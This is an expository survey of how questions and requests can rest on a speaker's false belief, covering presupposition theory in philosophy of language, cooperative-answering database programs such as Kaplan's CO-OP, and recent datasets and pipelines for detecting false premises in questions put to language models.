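# Instructions and questions that rest on a speaker's false belief

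## How a request can rest on a false belief

People often make requests based on a false belief. The request may be clear, and the person may have every right to make it, but they have assumed something untrue without saying so. Philosophers of language have argued since the 1890s about what happens when a speaker takes a falsehood for granted, though they have mostly considered statements. Computer scientists encountered the problem in the 1970s, when they wrote programs that let people query a database in ordinary English. It is now a practical problem for language models, and for software agents that book, browse and write code on someone's instructions.

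A traveller asks a ticket clerk for a seat on the 9:15 direct train, which the railway withdrew last month. A developer asks a colleague to fix the bug that logs users out when they change their password, not knowing that someone else on the team fixed it yesterday. The clerk and the colleague both understand what is being asked, and each knows, or could find out, that the speaker's belief is false.

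### Presupposition and common ground

A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted in a question or request without stating it. A false presupposition is one that is untrue when the speaker asks. Simons (2010), in *Presupposing*, notes that the linguist's notion differs little from the everyday notion of assuming something.

The classic example is the statement "The king of France is bald", made when France has no king. Bertrand Russell held in 1905 that the sentence is false, because part of its meaning is that a king exists. P. F. Strawson answered in 1950 that without a king the sentence is neither true nor false. Cohen (2008) describes them as disagreeing over whether the sentence entails or presupposes that there is a king. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives a definition based on Strawson's view, in which one sentence presupposes another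 if the second is true whenever the first is true or false.

Requests do not fit that definition as it stands, because people don't call requests true or false. In *Imperatives in dynamic pragmatics*, Roberts (2023) describes someone who asks the way to Harlem and is told "Take the A-train". A bystander can object with "No, take the M4 bus", but "That's false!" makes no sense as a reply. If a false presupposition caused problems only by leaving a sentence without a truth value, it could cause none for an order for a train ticket, which has no truth value anyway.

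Stalnaker (1973), in *Presuppositions*, had already attributed presuppositions primarily to people rather than sentences. On his account, a person presupposes something if they are disposed to talk as if it were true and as if their audience recognised this. A sentence has a presupposition only in the derived sense that using it would normally be inappropriate for someone who did not presuppose the same thing. The account covers requests and commands as well as statements, because speakers make all of them against a background of presumed common knowledge.

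That background is the common ground. In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) defines a proposition as common ground in a group if every member accepts it for the purpose of the conversation, every member believes that all accept it, every member believes that all believe that all accept it, and so on. To accept a proposition is to treat it as true for some reason, which need not be belief. A speaker presupposes whatever the speaker believes to be common ground, and can be wrong about it. The traveller thinks the clerk also believes that the 9:15 exists, but the clerk doesn't believe it does. The traveller therefore holds two false beliefs, one about the timetable and one about the clerk, and neither is corrected if the clerk says nothing.

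A speaker can accept a claim without believing it, so a false presupposition in a request does not prove that the speaker has a false belief. For example, a manager who knows that the 9:15 has left might ask for a seat on it to see how a new clerk copes. Usually, though, a speaker who makes such a request is mistaken.

### The negation test

Linguists detect presuppositions by changing the sentence around them. "It's the knave that stole the tarts" implies that somebody stole the tarts and that the knave did something illegal. "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" still has the first implication but not the second, so the first is a presupposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises trying questions, conditionals and "maybe" as well, since some implications survive negation but not the other changes.

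For commands, a teaching page, Eastern Illinois University's *Presuppositions of Questions and Commands*, looks at the two things a hearer might say in reply: that they will comply, or that they will not. Whatever both replies presuppose, the command presupposes. At the ticket counter the replies are these:

- I will book you a seat on the 9:15.
- I will not book you a seat on the 9:15.

Suppose a traveller tells a clerk, "Book me a seat on the 9:15." Whether the clerk replies "I will book you a seat on the 9:15" or "I will not book you a seat on the 9:15", the clerk talks as if there were a 9:15. Only the first reply implies that the traveller will get a seat, so the traveller is asking for the seat and presupposing the train. Likewise, a colleague who says "I will not fix the logout bug" speaks as if the bug were still there. To avoid presupposing the train, the clerk can say "There is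 no 9:15". Eastern Illinois University calls this a rejection, which means denying something that the command presupposes.

The test has limits, because a speaker may rely on things that the wording does not settle. "I will not book you a seat on the 9:15" makes sense when the train is full, so by the test the request does not presuppose a free seat. Yet people do not normally ask for a seat on a train they know to be full. A bibliography entry from the publisher John Benjamins gives the general principle that a speaker making a request must assume the hearer can comply. Kaplan draws a similar line for questions in *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*, a 1978 paper on database interfaces. "Did Sandy pass the prelims?" has the true answer "No" if Sandy never sat them, so strictly the question does not presuppose that Sandy did. But a questioner who knew that Sandy had not sat them would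 have no reason to ask. Kaplan calls this weaker assumption a presumption. The difference hardly matters to a clerk deciding what to do, since a traveller who is wrong about either the train or the free seat will not get the journey they asked for.

Some of this knowledge comes from experience of the world and not from grammar. In *Preconditions, Presupposition and Projection*, Roberts and Simons trace certain presuppositions to the preconditions of the event that a sentence describes. Their test is whether the supposed precondition "partly allowed for" the event. "The 9:15 was running, which partly allowed for booking a seat on it" passes. A Boston University handout on presupposition defines the term more narrowly. It the excludes, as mere everyday usage, a case in which Harry asks Bill to close the door because he assumes Bill left it open as usual, when Bill had not. A linguist may have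 good reason to exclude this case, but Bill has none, because he has to decide what to do about the door.

### Accommodation

Speakers often presuppose things that haven't been established, and hearers usually accept them without comment. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, called this accommodation. His rule is that if someone says something that requires a presupposition not yet in place, the presupposition comes into existence at that moment, within certain limits and provided that nobody objects. People who hear "All Fred's children are asleep" go on talking as if Fred had children, even if they didn't know he had any.

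Stalnaker explains why this is usually sensible. Alice tells Bob that she cannot come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob did not know she had a sister. Once she has spoken, both recognise that she takes the sister's existence to be common ground. Bob also assumes that people know whether they have sisters, so he comes to believe it too, which makes it common ground. The inference requires that the speaker plainly presupposes something and that the hearer believes it, which Bob does because he trusts Alice.

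At the ticket counter the second premise is missing, because the clerk knows the timetable better than the traveller does. Lewis compares conversation with baseball. A batter who walks to first base after three balls does not make the count four, whereas a conversation tends to adjust so that what people say is acceptable. Accommodation changes what two people treat as settled, but it cannot make a train run, and in that respect the timetable is like the baseball count.

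Letting a known falsehood pass can still be harmless. In another of Stalnaker's examples, Alice remarks that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher, and Bob knows that the glass holds Perrier. Bob can tell whom she means and the drink doesn't matter to her remark, so he may not correct her. An order that misdescribes its object can be just as harmless. Bob has less reason to let the mistake pass when Alice looks at his baby daughter and asks "how old is he?" He can say "it's a girl", or he can answer "She is ten months old" and leave Alice to accommodate the presupposition that the baby is a girl.

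### What the speaker can be wrong about

Requests can rest on different kinds of mistake, and the kind affects how a hearer might notice the mistake and what remains to be done.

| What is wrong | Instruction | How things stand |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | "Book me a seat on the 9:15 direct." | The railway has withdrawn the train. |
| Location or identity | "Correct the tax rate in the invoice file." | The program reads the rate from a different file. |
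| Current state | "Fix the bug that logs users out." | A teammate fixed it yesterday. |
| Cause | "Undo Tuesday's update, which is slowing the site down." | The update is harmless; a full disk is slowing the site. |
| Whether the act will achieve the goal | "Book me on the 10:05 so that I catch the noon ferry." | The 10:05 runs, but it reaches the port at 12:20. |

These kinds overlap. A withdrawn train and a fixed bug both used to exist, so either could be classed under existence or under current state. The useful difference is in what the speaker still needs. The developer only needs to hear that the code already works, while the traveller still has a journey to make.

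Mistakes about causes are harder to notice, because everything the speaker mentions may exist. Yu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *CREPE*, gathered questions from an internet forum, about a quarter of which contained a false presupposition. One person asked what takes up the 70 gigabytes that a one-terabyte disk seems to lack. This is a mistake about existence, since no space is missing and the two figures come from different ways of counting bytes. Another asked why, in today's high-tech world, we cannot reproduce Roman concrete or Damascus steel. The asker was right that nobody makes them the old way, but mistakenly supposed that the obstacle was technology rather than the loss of the exact recipes. Yu and colleagues concede that such presuppositions are very implicit, but count them because the person would not otherwise have asked.

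The negation test does not cover the ferry case. A clerk who says "I will not book you on the 10:05" presupposes nothing about ferries, and if the traveller had asked only for the 10:05, the words alone would not have revealed the error. The hearer has to know the traveller's plan to find it. Researchers in the 1980s used "misconception" for a user's false belief about objects, data or plans, and some of them studied plans in particular. Calistri (1989), in *Classifying and Detecting Plan-Based Misconceptions*, sorted the ways a user's plan can fail into fifteen categories, then reduced these to five types that a program could detect.

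### Requests with some other fault

A hearer can be stuck for reasons that have little to do with a false premise. If two trains leave at 9:15, one north and one south, the clerk may know that the traveller has a particular train in mind, but not which. In a similar case from Stalnaker, Alice gestures towards a woman in the corner and says "she is the senior senator from California", and Bob cannot tell which of several women she means. Strictly speaking, Alice is also mistaken about the common ground, since she thinks that one woman stands out for both of them. But unlike the clerk who hears a request for the withdrawn train and knows exactly what the traveller assumes, Bob does not know what Alice assumes, so he can neither go along with it nor deny it.

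Sometimes it is unclear whether the speaker assumes anything false. One question that Yu and colleagues list as ambiguous is how executives can hold board seats at several large companies. The asker may think that a board seat is a full-time job, or may be curious about how people arrange it.

A missing detail is a simpler problem than a false belief. For example, "Book me a seat to the coast on Friday" leaves out the time of the train, but the speaker may not believe anything false.

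Other requests are merely unwelcome to the hearer. Condoravdi and Lauer, in *Imperatives*, separate three parts of an ordinary directive: its content (what the addressee is to do), the message that the speaker wants this done, and the pressure on the addressee to do it. Someone who refuses is resisting the pressure. When Bob tells Alice that her sister can take a bus because the meeting is important, he rejects her plan but still accepts that she has a sister. A clerk who thinks the coach would be a nicer trip is in the same position. With the 9:15, the problem is in the content. The traveller still wants the seat, but nothing the clerk does could count as booking it.

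### Four ways to respond

A hearer who notices a false presupposition can do as the words say, change the request, tell the speaker or ask.

Literal compliance means carrying out a request as worded even though its premise is false. The clerk types 9:15 into the booking system, gets no result and reports "No seats on the 9:15." This is true, but the traveller may conclude that the train is merely full and come back tomorrow. If an out-of-date system does issue a ticket, the traveller pays for it and discovers on the platform that there is no such train. Kaplan uses a shop where no department sells knives to show how a true answer can mislead. Someone asks which of the departments that sell knives also sell blade sharpeners. The answer "None" is correct, but it strengthens the mistaken belief that some departments sell knives by leaving it uncorrected.

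Repair means replacing the request with one that serves the speaker's goal, with or without telling the speaker. Here the clerk might sell a seat on the 8:50, which arrives at about the same time but involves a change. That suits a traveller who only wanted to arrive before lunch, but is useless to one who picked the direct 9:15 because they cannot manage a change with a heavy case. If the clerk does not mention the switch, a traveller who does not read the ticket will turn up for the 9:15 and miss the 8:50.

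Correction means telling the speaker that the premise is false, as when the clerk says, "The 9:15 no longer runs." The traveller now knows the truth but still has no seat, and has to work out an alternative while knowing less about the trains than the clerk does. Correcting people also interrupts them, which is why Bob might not mention the mistake about the martini. The clerk may also be out of date. If the railway restored the train this morning, the clerk has raised a false alarm, meaning a rejection of a true presupposition, and has talked the traveller out of a train that is running.

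A clarifying question is one the hearer asks before acting, to find out what the speaker believes or wants. A clerk who asks "Does it have to be direct, or do you just need to be there by noon?" can then repair the request without guessing what the traveller needs. Asking takes time, and it may puzzle a traveller who does not yet know that anything is wrong. But a clerk who asks "Window or aisle on the 9:15?" accommodates the false presupposition and gives the traveller one more reason to believe the train exists.

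People often mix these responses. Someone who says "The 9:15 has gone, but I could put you on the 8:50 if you don't mind changing" corrects the traveller and offers a repair, but leaves the traveller to decide.

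## Checking a question's presuppositions against a database

Some database programs of the 1970s behaved like the clerk who says only "No seats on the 9:15." Kaplan, then at the University of Pennsylvania, illustrated the problem with an imaginary session. A user asks which students got an F in the course CIS500 in spring 1977, and the program returns an empty list. The user then asks whether anyone failed the course (no), how many people passed it (zero), and whether the university gave it that spring (no). All four answers are true, but after the first the user could reasonably have concluded that the whole class had passed.

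Kaplan called this stonewalling. He blamed it on designers who assumed that a literally correct answer is always cooperative. People who type questions in English will expect the program to follow the conventions of English conversation, in which someone who knows there was no such course says so.

### Presuppositions and presumptions

Kaplan defined a question's presuppositions and presumptions in terms of its direct answers, the replies that supply just what the questioner asked for. A presupposition follows from every direct answer, while a presumption follows from all of them or all but one.

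"What day does John go to his weekly piano lesson?" presupposes that John has a weekly lesson, because every direct answer, such as "Monday" or "Tuesday", implies that he does. The CIS500 question presumes, but does not presuppose, that the university gave the course. "Ann got an F" and "Ann and Bob got Fs" both imply that it did, but "None" does not.

Kaplan corrects both false presuppositions and false presumptions because, by a convention of conversation, a question should have more than one possible direct answer as far as the questioner knows. Someone who disbelieves a presupposition of their own question thinks that no direct answer can be right, while someone who disbelieves a presumption thinks that only one can be, and so already knows the answer.

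The wider notion is the useful one for a database, because questions beginning with "which", "who" or "how many" generally allow "none" or "zero" as an answer. A program that checked only for failed presuppositions would not detect the problem with the CIS500 question.

Strictly, the argument shows only that the questioner does not disbelieve the presumption, not that they believe it. For example, "Did Sandy pass the prelims?" has two direct answers, so anything that follows from "Yes" counts as a presumption, including the claim that Sandy passed, which the questioner is unsure about. The difference matters little in practice, because a user who merely wondered whether CIS500 had run also benefits from hearing that it had not.

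### How CO-OP finds the failed presumption

A program cannot list every answer to a question and then everything that follows from each. Kaplan avoided the problem by limiting the task to database queries and reading the presumptions off the structure of the sentence. His program, CO-OP, works like this:

1. It turns the question into a graph. Each node is a set that the user has mentioned, and each edge is a relation between two sets.
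2. It runs the whole graph as a query. If the result contains anything, it prints the answer and stops.
3. If the result is empty, it runs the connected parts of the graph as queries in their own right.
4. It reports an empty part that has no smaller empty part inside it.

The third step works because someone who asks such a question presumes that every connected part of it has something in it.

Suppose a railway has stations at York, Leeds and Whitby, and keeps this table of window seats:

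| Train | Destination | Window seat | Booked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:50 | York | 4A | Okafor |
| 8:50 | York | 7A | (unsold) |
| 11:20 | Leeds | 2A | Lind |

A manager asks, "Which passengers booked window seats on trains to Whitby?" The question involves four sets: passengers, window seats, trains and Whitby (a set with one member). They form a chain, because passengers book seats, seats are on trains and trains go to Whitby. The full query returns nothing, so the program tries the chain's nine smaller connected parts.

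| Part of the question | Result |
|---|---|
| passengers | Okafor, Lind |
| window seats | 4A, 7A, 2A |
| trains | 8:50, 11:20 |
| Whitby | on the list of stations |
| passengers who booked window seats | Okafor, Lind |
| window seats on trains | 4A, 7A, 2A |
| trains to Whitby | none |
| passengers who booked window seats on trains | Okafor, Lind |
| window seats on trains to Whitby | none |

Two parts of the question are empty, "trains to Whitby" and the longer phrase that contains it, "window seats on trains to Whitby". The program reports the shorter one, replying "I don't know of any trains to Whitby." If it had reported the longer one, the manager might have thought that the Whitby trains had only aisle seats. The reply also answers the original question, since nobody can have booked a seat on a train that does not exist.

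If the railway added a 14:05 to Whitby with an unsold window seat, all nine parts would have members, and the empty result would mean only that nobody had booked. CO-OP replied differently in such cases. Kaplan tried the program on a live database at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, which recorded research projects and their sponsors. In his sample session, the user asks what NASA Headquarters sponsors in numerical methods. CO-OP finds no failed presumption, so it reports finding nothing and offers a list of what NASA Headquarters sponsors in any field.

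### What the method needs and what it costs

CO-OP needed only the database and a lexicon linking English words to the database's contents. Its procedure for finding presumptions uses only the graph, so it works unchanged on a new database.

The drawback is that the method finds only presumptions expressed in the question's wording. Another of Kaplan's examples is "How many Bloody Marys did Bill down at the banquet?", which presumes that there was hard liquor at the banquet. The question doesn't mention liquor, so no part of the graph corresponds to that presumption, and a program would have to know that a Bloody Mary contains liquor to find it. Rewording a question can also change which presumptions the method finds. Kaplan thought this an advantage, because the correction then uses terms that the user understands.

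The checks require no extra queries when the original query succeeds. If it returns nothing, the number of extra queries depends on the length of the question. *An Overview of Cooperative Answering* (Gaasterland, Godfrey and Minker, 1992) describes an analysis that Janas published in 1981. A query with *n* conditions has 2^*n* − 2 subqueries, excluding the query itself and the empty one. "Which employees own red cars?" has four conditions: someone is an employee, that person owns something, the thing is a car, and the thing is red. That makes 14 subqueries. Janas skipped subqueries that split into unlinked parts, such as "employees and cars" without the owning, because they can fail only if one of the parts fails. This removes three of the 14, but in the worst case the total still grows exponentially with the number of conditions.

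A program that needs only one explanation can find it with far fewer queries. *Minimization in Cooperative Response to Failing Database Queries* (1994) shows that finding one minimal failing part of a query of length *N* takes only *N* further queries. A simple method is to leave out one element at a time, discarding it for good if the remaining query still returns nothing and putting it back otherwise. In the Whitby question, the result stays empty without the passengers and then without the window seats, so both are discarded. Leaving out either the trains or Whitby produces a result, so both stay, and the program finds "trains to Whitby" in four queries instead of nine. But a question can fail for several separate reasons, and finding about *N* minimal failing parts is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the queries grow.

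Even a few extra queries can be slow. In *A parallel algorithm for computing cooperative responses through a Web API*, Corella and Lewison applied the idea to web search, where a single query typically took 0.1 to 2 seconds. Running the subqueries one after another would have kept the user waiting too long, so their program sent many at once. Golshani reviewed a similar mechanism called SEAVE and thought it improved communication with users but required a lot of computation.

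### Mistakes that the check misses

CO-OP looks for a false presumption only when the result is empty. If the manager asks who booked window seats on trains to York or Whitby, CO-OP answers "Okafor", and the manager still believes that there are trains to Whitby. Kaplan's sample session contains a milder case. The user asks who the contact at NASA Headquarters is, presuming that there is only one. Each project has its own contact, and CO-OP prints them all without comment. The user can at least see the mistake from the long list, but the manager can't tell from Okafor's name that there are no trains to Whitby.

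A different gap concerns questions that could never have an answer. *Failures in Natural Language Systems* (Mays, 1980) gives the example "Which faculty take courses?" In a university database where only students can take courses, the result will always be empty. A reply that the database lists no faculty who take courses would be true, but the user might ask again next term, not realizing that faculty can't take courses.

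Mays separated extensional failures, which depend on a database's contents, from intensional failures, which depend on its structure. The contents may change if the university runs CIS500 next spring, but the database will not allow faculty to take courses unless someone redesigns it. To check the structure, the program needs a model of which kinds of things can have which relations. If the model has no "take" relation between faculty and courses, the program replies, "I don't believe that faculty can take courses", and adds that faculty teach courses and students take them. To find this information, it loosens one element of the failed combination at a time. Loosening "take" leads to what faculty do with courses, and loosening "faculty" leads to who takes them.

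Mays had implemented this check for nonexistent relationships and attributes, but had only outlined others. One would catch requests for meaningless calculations, such as an average social security number. Another dealt with out-of-date records. Someone who asks a naval database for a ship's position presumes that the record is current, but an enemy ship's record may be badly out of date even if those for friendly ships are current.

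Incomplete records are a problem for CO-OP as well. An empty result shows that a presumption is false only if the database contains everything relevant. If a clerk has not yet entered a new Whitby service, "There are no trains to Whitby" is false, but "I don't know of any trains to Whitby" is still true. Later database theory also covers cases in which the data may be at fault. In *The Complexity of Finding Missing Answer Repairs*, Comer and Tannen (2026) prove that finding the smallest change to a database that makes a missing answer appear is NP-hard for some kinds of query.

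### Relaxing the query

A user who learns that a presumption is false may still need something from the database. In the 1980s researchers began writing programs that repaired a failed query by looking for a similar one with an answer. In *Query Generalization*, Motro relaxed a failed query by weakening a condition, dropping it or substituting a broader category. For example, a request for female employees who earn more than $30,000 could become one for female employees who earn more than $20,000, or for all employees who earn more than $30,000.

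Motro used the results for both repair and diagnosis. The program first runs the queries that are only slightly more general than the original. If they all have answers, it treats the original failure as genuine and offers those answers instead. If one of them also returns nothing, the program generalises that query in turn, until it finds a failing query whose slightly broader versions all succeed. It reports that query as a possible misconception. For example, a search for Rubinstein's recordings of Chopin's third piano concerto returns nothing, and so does a search for recordings of that concerto by any pianist. This suggests that the problem is the concerto, and in fact Chopin never wrote a third.

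The diagnosis relies on the rule of thumb that users may be unsure whether their own query has an answer but tend to be confident that any broader query does. This is often right, but some users hope for an empty result. For example, a manager who searches for passengers still booked on the withdrawn 9:15 train wants to find none. If the railway has deleted the train from the database, the program will report a possible misconception about the 9:15, even though the manager knows it was withdrawn.

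At the University of Maryland, Gal and Minker built a system that combined structural and factual checks. It used integrity constraints, which are rules the database must satisfy whatever its current contents. Suppose that under one rule nobody is both a professor and a student, and under another everyone enrolled in a course is a student. A query for professors enrolled in a course must then fail, and the system can explain why without searching the records. If no constraint rules the query out, the system checks the current data for a false presupposition. Gaasterland and colleagues explain that constraints take priority because a query that breaks one can never succeed, whereas other failures may disappear when the data change.

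The Maryland group later added relaxation, which broadens a query that has no suitable answer. If there is no suitable flight from Washington's Dulles airport to New York's JFK, their system can look for any means of travel between the areas that the two airports serve. The substitute suits only some travellers, like the 8:50 that the clerk might sell in place of the 9:15. In *Cooperative Answers in Database Systems*, Gaasterland, Godfrey and colleagues let users state their restrictions in advance. In their example, a traveller from Washington to Paris refuses to pass through JFK, so the system leaves out a connection there and suggests a flight from Dulles. The Maryland researchers also favoured letting users choose from a menu of relaxed queries. They warned that a system that guesses a user's goals wrongly can be less helpful than one that ignores them.

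### How far the approach reaches

Sparck Jones (1988), in *Robust, cooperative and transportable natural language front ends to databases*, accepted that a program could correct users as Kaplan's did when it had the right information and could express it easily, but she doubted that this would cover many of the mistakes people make. In one of her examples, a database of suppliers and parts records the colour and weight of each part but not its material. A user asks, "Does Jones supply bronze screws?" A helpful reply would explain that the database has no information about materials. To give that reply, the program needs two facts that are not in the database, that bronze is a material and that material, like colour and weight, is a property of parts. Similarly, when a user asks whether Jones manufactures green parts and the database covers only supply, a message that "manufacture" is not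 in the lexicon leaves the user to work out what went wrong.

With only a database and a lexicon, CO-OP could find which part of a question was empty, but explaining the error often takes knowledge about the subject that no ordinary database contains. In the 1980s, researchers including McCoy, Pollack, and the team of Joshi, Webber and Weischedel worked on what such explanations should contain.

Sparck Jones also thought that identifying the mistake was harder than it looked. A question about a supplier called "Jons" may contain a typing error, or the user may believe that a supplier has that name. A program that silently changes "Jons" to "Jones" may answer a question the user didn't ask, so she advised showing users any correction. And because Kaplan's check comes after an empty result, users may have to wait and pay for a large search before learning that anything was wrong.

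She concluded that researchers could build respectable English interfaces to databases, but not yet ones that both handled mistakes well and could be easily adapted to new subjects. Explaining a mistake took detailed knowledge of the subject, which someone had to supply again for each new subject.

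## Finding false presuppositions in open-ended questions

Kaplan's CO-OP had two advantages that a general question-answering program lacks. Every question broke down into sets that the database already contained, and an empty result was a sign that something might be wrong. People can ask a search engine about anything, and it nearly always returns something. In *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) report that in January 2021 Google answered the title question with "Thomas Edison". Bing answered "When did Marie Curie discover Uranium?" with "1896". Edison was not a linguist and Curie did not discover uranium, but a name or a year gives the user no reason to doubt the question.

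Without a database, a program has to infer from ordinary prose what the asker assumes, then compare it with knowledge about the world. No source contains all of that knowledge, and writers seldom record what does not exist. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, someone asks for the stock symbol of Mars, the confectionery maker. Mars has none because its shares are not publicly traded, but an article about its chocolate bars may not mention this.

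### Extract, check and explain

Kim and colleagues divided the task into three steps, and many later systems use the same division.

1. **Extract the presuppositions.** Kim and colleagues wrote rules that look for words and constructions that usually signal one. "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" yields "some linguist invented the lightbulb". A possessive such as "Ecuador's flag" yields the claim that Ecuador has a flag, and "discovered that the sun rotates" yields the claim that the sun rotates.
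2. **Check each one against a source.** The source was a single Wikipedia article linked to the question. A model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another compared the presupposition with each sentence of the article, and one supporting sentence was enough.
3. **Write the reply.** If a presupposition fails the check, the program inserts it into a fixed sentence that begins "This question is unanswerable because we could not verify that". The wording is cautious because the claim might be true even though the article does not support it.

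The rules produced 162 presuppositions from 53 questions, and 83% were correct. Most of the errors were merely ungrammatical, but some were claims the asker had not made. For example, the rules turned "Bachelor's degree" into the claim that a bachelor has a degree.

Checking the presuppositions was much harder. The best version labelled 79% of them correctly, but always choosing the more common label would have scored 78%. Unlike that method, it did recognise some presuppositions with the less common label.

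Five raters compared possible replies to 100 questions with failed presuppositions. They preferred an explanation that named the presupposition over both a bare "This question is unanswerable" and the output of a system that searched all of Wikipedia. But the researchers had written the explanations by hand, so the raters were judging what a perfect pipeline would produce.

Kim and colleagues also looked for the problem in Natural Questions, a dataset of queries that people typed into Google. They attributed about 21% of its unanswerable questions to a presupposition that the linked article did not support, though such a presupposition may still be true. Yu and colleagues, who built CREPE, estimated that less than 5% of all questions in the dataset have a false presupposition.

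### Newton's third law in three steps

In one CREPE question, someone asks how any action can happen if everything has an equal and opposite reaction, since the reaction should balance it out. The asker has Newton's third law right but assumes that both forces act on the same object. When you push a trolley, it pushes back on you, not on itself, so your push can still move it.

Extraction can fail because the question never mentions objects. Rules like those of Kim and colleagues would turn the phrase "the opposite reaction" into the claim that there is an opposite reaction, which is true. A language model asked to list the presuppositions might do better, but it could also stop at "every action has an equal and opposite reaction". That is also true, so the false presupposition would go undetected.

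If the program extracts the claim that both forces act on the same object, it then needs a passage about which objects the forces act on. A passage that only states the law closely matches the asker's words but does not correct the mistake. Yu and colleagues tested a system that fetched five Wikipedia passages for each question and then classified the question. They examined 50 false presuppositions that the system had missed and attributed roughly 85% of the misses to the search. Some passages were off topic, some were on topic but did not address the presupposition, and some contained only indirect evidence.

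The program can still write a bad explanation. Yu and colleagues asked a 2022 version of OpenAI's GPT-3 the Newton question six times, with small variations. One reply contained the false claim that the reaction is not always instantaneous, and another the false claim that a wall pushes back with much less force than you apply. No reply identified the asker's mistake. GPT-3 is long out of date, but the example shows how a correction can replace one false belief with another.

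Yu and colleagues trained smaller models to write corrections, but the models did badly without good evidence. Raters scored their corrections as high as 1.9 out of 3 when the models were given a good human answer, and 0.6 when they were given retrieved passages. Corrections written by people scored 2.7.

### How CREPE got its labels

Yu and colleagues took the questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. It can take an expert to tell whether a question rests on a mistake, so annotators read each question alongside the comment that the forum's readers had upvoted most. They discarded questions that were subjective or too personal, then judged whether the comment identified a false presupposition. If it did, they wrote down the presupposition and a correction. Two annotators worked on each question independently, and others settled their disagreements.

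The finished dataset has 8,466 labelled questions, of which 2,202 (26%) contain a false presupposition. This share depends on the method, which counted a mistake only if the top comment pointed it out. Yu and colleagues note that another team found 10% on the same forum, because that team left out comments that only partly rejected a question. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) examined 100 questions that people had put to language models and found false presuppositions in about 13%.

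Yu and colleagues sorted a random sample of 50 of the mistaken questions by type.

| Type | Share | What the person asked | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| False predicate | 30% | How do power plants store current? | They don't store it. |
| False property | 22% | How do martial artists punch cement blocks without breaking a hand? | The blocks are not very strong. |
| False relation between facts | 22% | How does anything happen if each action has an equal reaction? | The two forces act on different objects. |
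| False clause | 14% | If steam has to be at 100 degrees, why don't saunas burn people? | What people call steam can be much cooler. |
| Non-existent thing | 6% | What uses up the missing space on a hard disk? | No space is missing. |
| Overlooked exceptions | 4% | How do insects survive winter with such short lives? | Some live longer. |

The remaining question either had no false presupposition or was labeled incorrectly. The sample is small, but only three of the 50 questions were about something that does not exist, the kind of mistake CO-OP looked for. A program that checked only whether things exist would miss most of the mistakes in CREPE.

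Annotators sometimes disagreed because the wording was ambiguous. One person asked why boiling water has round bubbles but ice has six-sided crystals, when the molecules are "the same in either state". The asker is right if "the same" means the same chemical, but wrong if it means that the molecules behave the same way. In other cases, such as the question about executives who sit on several boards, annotators could not agree whether the asker had assumed anything false.

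These disputes limit the score that even a careful person can reach. Yu and colleagues asked two people to label 186 questions using a web search but not the top comment. They scored 70.9 out of 100, on a measure that gives equal weight to questions with and without false presuppositions. With the comment, people scored 85.1. The researchers examined 44 errors made without the comment and attributed 34% to ambiguity, 23% to contradictory information on the web, and 9% to disagreement over whether the mistake mattered. For example, someone who asks why things look darker when wet may not need to hear that a few things don't.

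The best automatic system without the comment scored 67.1, while a classifier that saw only the question scored 66.9, so searching Wikipedia added almost nothing. The classifier had probably learned how mistaken questions tend to be phrased, which would not help it explain what was wrong with them.

### Natural and constructed questions

CREPE contains mistakes that people really make, but when a model misses one, it is hard to tell whether the model lacks the relevant fact or has it and doesn't apply it. Researchers can separate these possibilities by writing the questions themselves.

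Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, had twenty people write 2,365 questions with obvious false presuppositions, such as "How far can a fish walk on the street?" The writers then changed each question as little as possible to remove the false presupposition. For example, they changed a request to name software developed by Edison into one about Bill Gates. The two questions in each pair of the resulting dataset, FalseQA, look alike, so phrasing gives a program little help, and a program that rejects every question gets half of them wrong.

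Hu and colleagues found that models often had the facts needed to spot a false presupposition. GPT-3 answered that tiger eggs are larger than chicken eggs, but it answered no when asked directly whether tigers lay eggs. FalseQA's drawback is that few people would ask its questions in earnest. Hu and colleagues noted that the newly released ChatGPT already handled these questions satisfactorily. However, a model can handle a question about walking fish and still miss the mistake about Newton's law.

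Some datasets fall between these two. Daswani, Sawant and Kim (2024) built the question pairs in *Syn-QA2* automatically, partly by replacing a name in a true statement from Wikidata, a public database of facts. This makes the labels more certain than CREPE's and lets researchers choose obscure subjects, on which Daswani and colleagues found false assumptions harder to detect. But a random replacement may produce a mistake that nobody would make. (QA)², a 2023 dataset, uses real search-engine queries, so like CREPE it can show what people get wrong when they want an answer.

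In *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), models answer from passages supplied with the question, and a false presupposition is one that those passages contradict. For instance, the user might ask about a company's Mars division when the passages show that it has none. This avoids having to check a claim against all the world's knowledge. The researchers used language models to introduce six kinds of defect into answerable questions or their passages, including false premises, contradictions and missing information.

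A model gets credit only if it refuses for the right reason. Across all six kinds of defect, the best model earned credit in 73.0% of cases when it had one document and 47.4% when it had several. GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the single-document cases where it should have, but when it refused, it gave the right reason only 54.1% of the time. A user who is told only that something is wrong with a question still has to find the false belief alone.

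### Variations on the pipeline

Later systems have mostly replaced Kim and colleagues' handwritten rules with language models. *PreWoMe* (Han, Park and Lee, 2023) has GPT-4 list a question's presuppositions, then keeps the list in the model's input as a kind of working memory. GPT-4 uses the question and the list to write a comment on what is wrong and an instruction for answering, then uses the comment and instruction to write the answer. For the question "Who is the only Indian to win the Oscar for music?", it lists the claim that only one Indian has won, identifies the claim as false and writes an instruction to correct it. PreWoMe also adds to every list the presupposition that the question has a single clear answer, so that it can treat an ambiguous question as one with a false presupposition.

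Han and colleagues checked 395 of the extracted presuppositions and found that the questions assumed 391 of them. GPT-4 therefore rarely invented presuppositions, but the check didn't measure how many it missed, and the difficulty in the Newton question is finding the presupposition. The whole system recognised 74.4% of the questions with false presuppositions. When the researchers removed the extraction step and asked for the comment and instruction directly, the answers to these questions were hardly better than GPT-4's ordinary ones.

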